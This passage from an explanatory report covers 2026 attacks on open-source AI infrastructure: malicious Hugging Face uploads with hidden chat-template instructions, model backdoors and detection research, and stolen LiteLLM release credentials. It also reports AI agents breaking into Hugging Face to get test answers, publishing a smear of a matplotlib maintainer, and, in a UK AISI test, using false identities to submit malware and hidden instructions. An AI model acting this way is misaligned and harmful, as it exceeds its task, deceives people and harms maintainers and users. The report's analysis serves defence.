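Yang also advises maintainers to take over a promising pull request, have an agent finish it and merge it without waiting for the author. This is a useful protection because the author could no longer change the code after the takeover, but the maintainer would lose a chance to judge the author.

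Limits on newcomers do little to stop attackers who already have access. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious XZ releases came from an account the project trusted. Chiang thinks projects mainly lack reviewers and careful control of permissions. This is a fair criticism of projects that only restrict outside contributions, but a limit that saves reviewers' time also adds to the review capacity Chiang wants.

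### How open a project should be

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies for contributors in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. About half required disclosure, and 74% required a person to take part. Hora and Robbes count Transformers among the projects that welcome AI, quoting the sentence from further down its guide. That classification is accurate, but the count doesn't show that the project asks newcomers to follow a stricter rule.

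Contributors to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, have debated whether to go further. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, Jake, who sorts many of the project's incoming pull requests, proposed requiring first-time contributors to write their own code. He argued that people learn a project by struggling with it, and that using an agent lets them skip the struggle. His own first contribution, a two-word correction, took him a long time and taught him how to do more. Another participant quoted a milder rule from mypy, a tool for checking Python code. The mypy project discourages newcomers from using language models and closes any of their pull requests that a model mostly wrote.

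Several participants had doubts. One noted that some of SciPy's most valuable contributors contribute only once. They maintain related software, run into a real bug and fix it. A ban could force them to redo work they had finished with an agent's help. Another thought the rule would mainly affect people who read rules, and that those people had never been the problem. Jake himself admitted that a declaration by the contributor would be an imperfect way to enforce it.

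Reviewers have good reasons to want restrictions. Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, describes receiving three AI-written pull requests for the same problem in one day at Apache DataFusion, a database project. The project's main difficulty had always been finding time to review, and Saucer could have given the problem to an agent just as easily. In the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), maintainers of the game engine Godot say that reviewing is tedious, but that they used to find it rewarding because they were teaching somebody who might become a maintainer. They find it harder to give up their free time when their advice goes to a machine.

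Some projects have stopped accepting outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) names Flue and tldraw, whose maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the changes. Strangers can then no longer earn trust in the usual way, by contributing code, which is how Jia Tan earned it. But fewer people also know the code, and nobody is being trained to replace those who leave. Lasse Collin was in that position when Jia Tan offered to help with XZ Utils.

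Hugging Face rejected blocking people by account age or number of past contributions, because this would shut out real beginners. Its reasons are mostly about fairness and education, but there is also a security reason. A project that wants several maintainers who can check one another has to recruit them, and some of them will start as beginners with an agent. Transformers now asks newcomers to write their first change themselves. This takes an honest beginner an afternoon or two and a determined attacker about as long, so its main value is reducing the number of pull requests.

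Hugging Face also lets contributors bypass the queue by publishing a new model's code on its hub. The guide calls this "the lowest-friction way to add a model". It saves the maintainers work, but only because none of them has to review the code.

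## The Hugging Face Hub, where anyone can upload

A contributor to Transformers has to persuade a maintainer before other people receive the code, but anyone with an account can upload to the Hugging Face Hub. A model or dataset can be public within minutes, and other people check it only afterward, if at all. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in late November, more than human reviewers could realistically check.

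### Names, badges and download counts

People who download a model therefore rely on indirect signs: the account name, a badge if Hugging Face has verified the organization behind it, the number of downloads and likes, and the results of automated scans. The account name is much more helpful to someone who knows exactly which name to expect than to someone who found the model by searching.

In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The real model's address was openai/privacy-filter, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, while the fake was under an account called Open-OSS. The security company HiddenLayer found the fake on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) explains that the fake page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to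 OpenAI's real documentation, but also told users to run a program that came with the download. On Windows, this program installed malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The fake topped the Hub's list of trending repositories in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count therefore didn't show that many people trusted the repository, as a high count normally would.

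These accounts on the Hub were probably sock puppets. They only had to click a button to influence a ranking program, whereas the accounts that seem to have pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils had to write messages that a person would believe.

Nobody knows how many people the fake harmed. Many of the downloads may have been automatic, and the malware worked only if a Windows user started the program. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories containing nearly the same malicious program, uploaded from another account on 24 April, 13 days before the discovery.

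In October, the company Pluto Security found many fake copies of Qwen2, a popular open model, that attackers used to mine cryptocurrency. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Its popularity therefore can't have come from people who were satisfied with the model.

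In its guidance on pickle files, Hugging Face advises people to load models from users and organizations they trust and to rely on signed commits. A signature makes it harder for someone else to publish changes in an honest uploader's name. Like an attestation for a software package, it shows where a file came from but not whether the file is safe; the owner of the Open-OSS account, for example, could have signed every commit.

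### When loading a model runs code

An ordinary loader runs any command in a pickle file. Restricted loaders allow only a fixed set of safe operations, and PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, through its `weights_only` setting. But restricted loaders frequently refuse harmless models too, according to *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickle files. A user whose model won't load may switch the restriction off. The paper examined 10,023 popular Hub repositories created over the previous year and found that pickle was still common.

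The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions for the loader to carry out. A safetensors file begins with a list of each tensor's name, shape and position (a tensor is a block of numbers), and the rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Düzgün explains that the loader also rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program at the end.

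But safetensors protects only the weights, not the Python code that comes with some models. The `trust_remote_code` option in Transformers lets this code run. The library runs it before reading any weights, so their format makes no difference.

The option's name describes the decision accurately, but users often face that decision when an error message tells them what to change to get a model to work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recommends reading the Python files first and then requesting that exact version of the repository every time. Requesting the same version matters because the owner can replace the files at any moment without any maintainer's approval.

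Even a cautious user depends on the loading software having no serious bugs. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reported a flaw that let malicious models run code.

### The malicious uploads of autumn 2026

Düzgün's count of repositories came from a search for malicious models in GGUF, a format that many people use to run models on their own computers. The search, on 26 November, found five from two uploaders. Together, the five models had 2,428 downloads.

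All five had altered chat templates. A chat template is code that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives, and these added instructions that never appeared in the chat window. In three of the models, the instructions told an AI agent to download and run a script. The other two had a Windows remote-control program hidden at the end of the file, which GGUF loaders don't read, and the template made the model output a request for the user to run a command that would start the program.

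The uploader of those two models had published them with harmless templates and changed the templates only on the day of the search, so someone who read them a week earlier would have found nothing wrong. A thorough scan of the file could have found the hidden program, but Düzgün reports that antivirus software missed one of the two copies because that copy was compressed. Switching to safetensors would have prevented the hidden program but not the hidden instructions, since models in that format also have chat templates.

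Five models out of 3.3 million is a tiny share, but the figure covers only GGUF files still online that day, so it leaves out other kinds of attack and anything Hugging Face had already removed.

At least four of the five had names that advertised them as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone had removed the model's safety training. The original developers rarely publish such versions, so users usually have no official account to look for. They are also popular. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the Hub had more than 6,500 models with such tags in July.

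By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But the German site found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that users have already saved.

Two days before Düzgün's search, the security company JFrog had found a credential-stealing program that a new account had uploaded disguised as a version of Meta's Llama model. JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the program. The program first stole credentials from the agent's own machine, and fourteen seconds after the upload it published the agent's database password and its key for a paid AI service. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

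This was a clumsy attack, but about five hours later the same account published a second fake, which contained code and no weights. It had no pickle file for a scanner to examine, and ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the programs had stolen anything from a real victim.

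Some attackers use the Hub only as free web hosting. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept malware on the Hub and stored stolen data there in private datasets. In December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that pages offering video game cheats were leading visitors to malware that steals personal information. These schemes can reach people who have never tried to run an AI model. They also benefit from the Hub's good reputation, since companies that use it for work can't easily block it.

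Hugging Face acted quickly in the cases where the dates are known, but outsiders had found the uploads first. The company's own scanners are meant to detect such uploads without outside reports.

### What a scan can find

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scanner checks every file in a repository after each commit. The scan happens after the upload and, according to an older copy of the page, can take a few minutes. If it finds a problem, visitors see a warning, and the company advises the owner to remove the file. An honest owner will probably do so, but Hugging Face staff have to step in if the owner is an attacker.

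The Hub also shows scan results from outside companies, including JFrog and Protect AI. Protect AI began its partnership with Hugging Face in October 2024 and had scanned four million models by the time it published *4M Models Scanned*. The scanners have to judge whether code is harmful, because code inside model weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face acknowledges in *Third-party scanner*.

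*DITTO* reports that PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses to scan pickle files, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. People who see that many false warnings may reasonably start to ignore them. Scanners can also miss real attacks, because a scanner and a loader may interpret the same file differently.

A stricter approach is to list the functions that a normal model needs and flag everything else. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that does this. In a test, it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. PickleScan did much worse, but it was tested on different files. Trail of Bits also made the malicious files itself, by inserting harmful code into ordinary ones, so the test doesn't show how well the tool would work against an attacker who had studied it.

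All these scanners look for code, but **a model can be harmful without containing any**. Someone could train a model to write insecure programs whenever a request contains a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The harmful behavior would be spread through the model's weights, which are only numbers, so storing them in a safetensors file would not remove it.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary tests missed hidden behavior and further safety training failed to remove it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model with a hidden behavior connected to Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter. That text stood out when the model's internal activity was compared with another model's, but someone checking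 an unfamiliar upload may have no suitable model for comparison.

More specialized methods have made progress. A Microsoft scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger, the phrase that sets off the hidden behavior, without knowing it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The paper cautions that the scanner offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

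Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish how often the scanner raises false alarms. The true rate could be as high as about 20% and still produce no false alarms in 13 models. Even a 1% rate would mean more than 30,000 false alarms across the Hub.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the model, by using the weights alone to score each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-scoring item was part of the trigger phrase. However, the two models were very small by current standards, and the method can fail against an attacker who expects it. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still did in some part of the weights.

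Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments, and the Hub attackers described above didn't need such sophisticated methods. For now, a clean scan is decent evidence that a file won't attack the machine that loads it. But it reveals almost nothing about how the model was trained, so users still have to rely on the uploader for that.

### The intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face has to open uploaded files too, because its servers process datasets that users put on the Hub. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in this processing and run code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the intruder collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers.

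Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users run on its site. It had also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-made bundles for running software) and found them clean.

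A company's assurance that nobody altered its software packages is stronger than the same assurance about the public models it hosts. The company can compare a few packages with copies that it knows are good, but it's much harder to show that nobody altered any of several million models.

Hugging Face already knew that a system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not who was running it. AI-based monitoring had helped the company detect the attack, and it wanted to use AI again to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained many real attack commands, so the company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

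On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could break into computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models guessed that the Hub might hold solutions to the test, ExploitGym, and broke in to get them. OpenAI had not directed them to do this. It linked its models to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

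That later account attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset on the Hub. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they concluded that roughly 700 agents were involved.

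The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI first said the agents had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later corrected this, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. Network restrictions had kept the agents out of the Hub's main database, but they got into an internal one with five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests.

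According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents also gained permission to change a small number of source code repositories. A saboteur would value this far more than test answers, since many other companies install Hugging Face's software. There is no sign that the agents used the permission, but at that point the main thing protecting those companies was the agents' lack of interest in sabotage.

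Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had reached. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs act for an account, and to review recent activity. This was worth doing even for people whose data the agents had not touched. During the intrusion, the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online, all of which allowed changes. Anyone else who found one could have uploaded a file under a name that other users trusted.

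## Stolen maintainer access: the LiteLLM releases of 2026

In October 2026, an attacker used a publicly exposed credential to publish malware under the trusted LiteLLM name. The project's users had already received malicious releases in March, and its maintainers acted honestly in both cases.

### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

LiteLLM connects a company's applications to the AI models they use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers each have their own request format. LiteLLM lets developers use one format for more than 100 services, according to the Korean article *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Heroku's *LiteLLM AI integration now available* (2025) adds that LiteLLM can track spending and try another model when the first one fails.

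Developers can use LiteLLM as a library inside a single program or run it as a gateway, a server that passes a whole team's requests on to model providers. The gateway keeps the team's keys to every provider in one database. This improves security because employees don't need copies of the keys, but anyone who breaks into the gateway can take all of them at once. In *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, Cornelißen (2026) writes that the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems are stored in the gateway.

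### March 2026: a compromised security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its CI machines. In late February, according to Trend Micro, an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's own CI system. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, announced the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to add malware to 76 of the 77 labeled versions of a component that projects use to run Trivy on GitHub.

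LiteLLM did not require a fixed version of Trivy, so its machines ran a malicious one. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name two other causes: all testing and publishing steps shared one environment, and LiteLLM kept long-lived release credentials in it. A tool that only needed to read code could therefore also read the credentials used to publish releases.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without using the project's release process. They uploaded version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but a token stolen from the CI machines explains the uploads better. The malicious code was never in the main repository, so code review would not have caught it.

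Version 1.82.8 ran its malware whenever Python started, even for a program that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. This made the malware more powerful but also easier to notice. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware itself launched Python, which started another copy of the malware, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. A developer named McMahon investigated after this happened on his computer and published what he found. Attackers' programming mistakes helped expose both this malware and the earlier XZ Utils backdoor, which Andres Freund discovered by looking into a slow login.

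The attackers then tried to discredit the warning. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, they used a network of automated accounts to flood the public report on GitHub with comments. They also used a maintainer's stolen account to close the report as "not planned". A user who saw this could have concluded that a maintainer had read and dismissed the report. Accounts that may have been fake also pressed Lasse Collin in 2022, but they were trying to win authority for someone rather than stop people from hearing about an attack.

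PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's account, and deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Users of the official container image were unaffected because it did not depend on the compromised packages. But in August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that over 2,500 organizations, and hundreds of thousands of CI pipelines, may have had credentials exposed. Exposure on this scale is possible in 40 minutes because many CI machines install the newest version of a package every time they run. The estimate covers credentials that attackers could have taken, and does not show how many they used.

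Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for six days. It replaced the credentials that the attackers could have reached and checked each of its previous 20 PyPI releases against the matching code in the repository. It also hired Mandiant, Google's security-investigation company, and a smaller firm, Veria Labs.

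The project resumed on 30 March with a new release pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff had planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach release credentials, and to replace the long-lived PyPI password with Trusted Publishing. The team fixed the versions of outside components in its GitHub workflows and planned to wait before adopting new versions of other packages. It deleted about 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of the code), which an attacker might have used to run unwanted workflows. Soon afterward it began paying outsiders who reported serious weaknesses.

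LiteLLM also started signing its container images. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to confirm that a release came from LiteLLM, even if someone had stolen the credentials for uploading it. This would have helped against the March attackers, who could upload packages but had no part in the official release process.

### October 2026: the official pipeline publishes malware

The next attack started about two months later, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to the company's copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running code agents. Staff noticed the file quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never canceled the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the fullest account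 of the attack and corrects some of the company's earlier statements.

The platform's agents needed GitHub access to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given the platform a token from its GitHub organization owner's account, with all of the owner's permissions. Somebody else decides whether to merge an agent's proposed changes, so a separate account that could only open pull requests would have been enough. The theft of that account's token would have done much less harm.

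On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the owner's token. GitHub normally requires an owner to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but not when someone uses that type of token. The attacker then collected credentials from LiteLLM's CI machines, including tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also searched the company's other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

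The attacker could now pose as three people, and at first tried to look like a normal team proposing a change. The change would have made the release system take its code from a malicious repository. LiteLLM's strict approval rules for the release system blocked the merge, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off and added the change.

The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally, an engineer had to start each release, and a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. But earlier the same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could publish bug fixes more often, and any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

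The official pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, or 4:40 a.m. on the US West Coast. The company learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI stopped offering the package at 13:23. The malicious container images stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the few people who could remove them. Giving fewer people that access makes it harder to steal, but a project also needs someone who can use it at any hour.

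Container users fared worse than in March. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, the `latest` and `main-stable` tags both pointed to malicious images, so even companies that requested the stable version could have received malware. Enterprise customers who used a separate private registry were not affected.

LiteLLM responded by removing every account from its GitHub organization except one that it was confident the attacker had not reached. It also began revoking every credential for its internal systems and outside suppliers, including those it had no specific reason to suspect.

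### Who installed it

Like one of the March versions, the October release ran its malware every time Python started. Cornelißen reports that the malware collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. It also installed a backdoor. A company therefore had to remove both LiteLLM and the malware's other files, and replace every credential that the machine could reach.

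Martin cites findings by the security company Wiz that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this fitted a known crime in which thieves run AI models on other people's accounts at the owners' expense.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but this is a poor guide to the number of victims. One company's CI machines may download the same package hundreds of times, while a single container image can end up on many servers. On 31 October, Neely (2026) pointed out in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the release. Five days earlier, Martin had found no organization that had publicly confirmed a breach. Companies often keep such breaches private, so some may have gone unreported.

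The attacker's identity is also unknown, as is why more than four months passed between the exposure of the master key and its first known use. The attacker may have found the key only in October, or may have bought it from someone who had found it earlier. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule the same week as the release. That may have been bad luck, or an attacker already inside its systems may have noticed the change and taken advantage of it.

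### Which changes held

LiteLLM's changes after March made the second attack harder in some ways, but they did not stop it.

| Protection | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Strict approval rules for the release system | Stopped the attacker's first attempt, then failed when the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off |
| Official pipeline with short-lived upload credentials | The attacker used the pipeline instead of uploading directly to PyPI |
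| Signed container images | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Fewer credentials on CI machines | Failed; the attacker took two engineers' tokens from them |
| Replacing exposed credentials | LiteLLM did this in March but missed the master key in May |
| Fixed versions of outside components | Not tested, because the attacker did not need a compromised component |

In its first report on the October attack, LiteLLM said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

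Jensen and Wang's later account suggests that the controls were much less independent than this. The attacker got all three identities starting from one forgotten key. Requiring two engineers to take part adds little protection if a thief can find both of their tokens in the same place.

The approval rules worked for a while. They forced the attacker to turn off a protection, which leaves a clear entry in the organization's log. But a log entry helps only if someone sees it in time to stop the release. If the pipeline had automatically waited several hours after any change to its own rules, staff would have had a chance to wake up and cancel the release.

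The office device was probably the strongest protection, since a thief can't copy a physical object over the internet. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove this requirement too. They think the attacker preferred to use two engineers' tokens because it would attract less attention. Keeping the device might not have prevented the attack, but it would have forced the attacker to take another visible step. During the week of the attack, LiteLLM had given up this protection to release bug fixes faster.

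Both attacks also depended on someone failing to finish replacing exposed credentials. The March attack on LiteLLM was possible because Aqua Security had left some exposed credentials usable. Two months later, LiteLLM made much the same mistake, despite having just replaced its credentials in an emergency. People probably find it easier to replace credentials thoroughly after an attack than after a small error that seems to have caused no harm.

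LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and began signing releases without a stored key in mid-November. This removes a key that an attacker could steal, but it would not have prevented the October attack, in which the attacker used the official pipeline for signing. The company also announced a new release schedule and a trial of versions with long-term support. Fewer urgent releases could reduce the pressure to relax approval rules.

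### Other stolen releases, and a deceived maintainer

Attackers used similar methods in December 2024 against Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. They published malicious versions through its automated release process, and these versions mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. A few days later, they published more with an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked. As with LiteLLM, a modern release process gave little protection while an older credential still worked.

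In September 2026, attackers compromised MemOS, MemTensor's software for giving language models and AI agents a memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they altered a Python package and a package on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, so that both stole developers' credentials. Credentials stolen this way may let attackers publish other packages, as when the theft from Trivy led to the theft from LiteLLM.

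LiteLLM's master key was already public in October, so nobody had to deceive a maintainer to get it. In March 2026, by contrast, an attacker reportedly deceived a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, through personal contact and gained the access needed to publish malicious versions. Of these cases, the axios case is the clearest example of social engineering aimed at credentials.

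Jia Tan spent more than two years persuading Collin to share authority over XZ Utils. The axios attacker instead wanted a maintainer's credentials, and stealing those doesn't require a role in the project or a record of useful patches. The maintainer only has to make one mistake, perhaps in a conversation unrelated to the code. Advice to be wary of strangers who ask for commit access would not cover such an attack.

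Attacks with stolen access are also much faster. The March attackers reached LiteLLM five days after altering Trivy, and the October attacker published malware 11 days after first using the master key.

But a stolen account has an honest owner, who may notice a release they did not start or an approval they did not give. Jia Tan's account had no such owner, and the XZ Utils backdoor circulated for five weeks. LiteLLM's malicious releases lasted less than three hours, but that was long enough for the attackers to steal credentials.

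## AI agents that put pressure on maintainers in 2026

In two cases in 2026, AI agents tried to get code accepted by putting pressure on a project's maintainers. Unlike the people who used stolen access to publish malicious LiteLLM releases, these agents needed a maintainer's approval. One attacked a maintainer's reputation after he refused its code. The other used false identities to press for malicious code to be accepted during a British government test. Neither agent got its code merged.

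### The matplotlib episode

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to open a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The pull request offered a small gain in speed. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended through its own online accounts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the pull request. His explanation referred to the agent's own website, according to Mossdorf in *WTF*.

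The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, it accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It also complained that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" (quoted in 404 Media). The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to write the code himself. The maintainers later dropped the idea because they judged that the gain depended too much on the machine.

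One reader objected that a human beginner would have wasted their time too, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on its merits. The first point is fair, but an agent that treats a refusal as an insult might also have objected to a rejection on technical grounds.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. His estimate is rough, but it suggests that one agent can lead real people to pressure a maintainer without using sock puppets. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that an AI system had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted the error.

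### What is known of the operator

The agent's operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It was supposed to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional".

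The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines appeared, because the agent could edit the file itself. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

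Outsiders cannot check most of this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's involvement, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Much of his case rests on the account's activity record. He found that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Software was therefore almost certainly running the account. But an operator needs only a few seconds to send an instruction, so the record is weak evidence about whose idea the attack was.

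404 Media was skeptical of such stories in general, pointing to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people had posed as agents to produce behavior that seemed striking. Researchers at Anthropic (2026) cite the Shambaugh episode as a "real-world warning sign" and describe the agent as autonomous, though Shambaugh himself is less certain that it was.

Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the maintainer being attacked, but the distinction matters more for preventing future attacks. If the operator ordered this one, better ways to identify operators might discourage others. If the agent acted alone, people who mean no harm could cause the same trouble by leaving an agent unsupervised. The account became inactive on GitHub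 after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

### A British test that reached real people

The second case is much better documented because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running the agents itself. AISI is a government organization that tests what new AI models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. It published its *Incident Report* on 4 August 2026, a week after discovering what had happened.

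AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. An agent had to break into a network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download the tools they needed. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were common among organizations that test frontier models.

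In a number of runs, AISI mistakenly gave agents on the newer, more difficult range a prompt written for the older one. This made the task harder and led the agents to believe they could not solve it without going beyond its intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more extreme methods. However, some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain their behavior. No prompt told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering. AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

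Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The nine runs were about a fifth of all Mythos 5 runs, but that is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

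AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for about three days. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time. It has since started building one and tightening limits on internet access. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had also searched around 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behavior.

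### The malicious pull request

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 came to treat myNetwork, a real open-source project unrelated to the test, as a way into the test network. One reason was that the developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

The agent researched the people behind the project, created several false identities and used one to submit a pull request. It described the change as a useful update, but the code also contained a program for installing malware. The agent separately sent developers deceptive messages and tried to get their AI coding assistants to follow hidden instructions.

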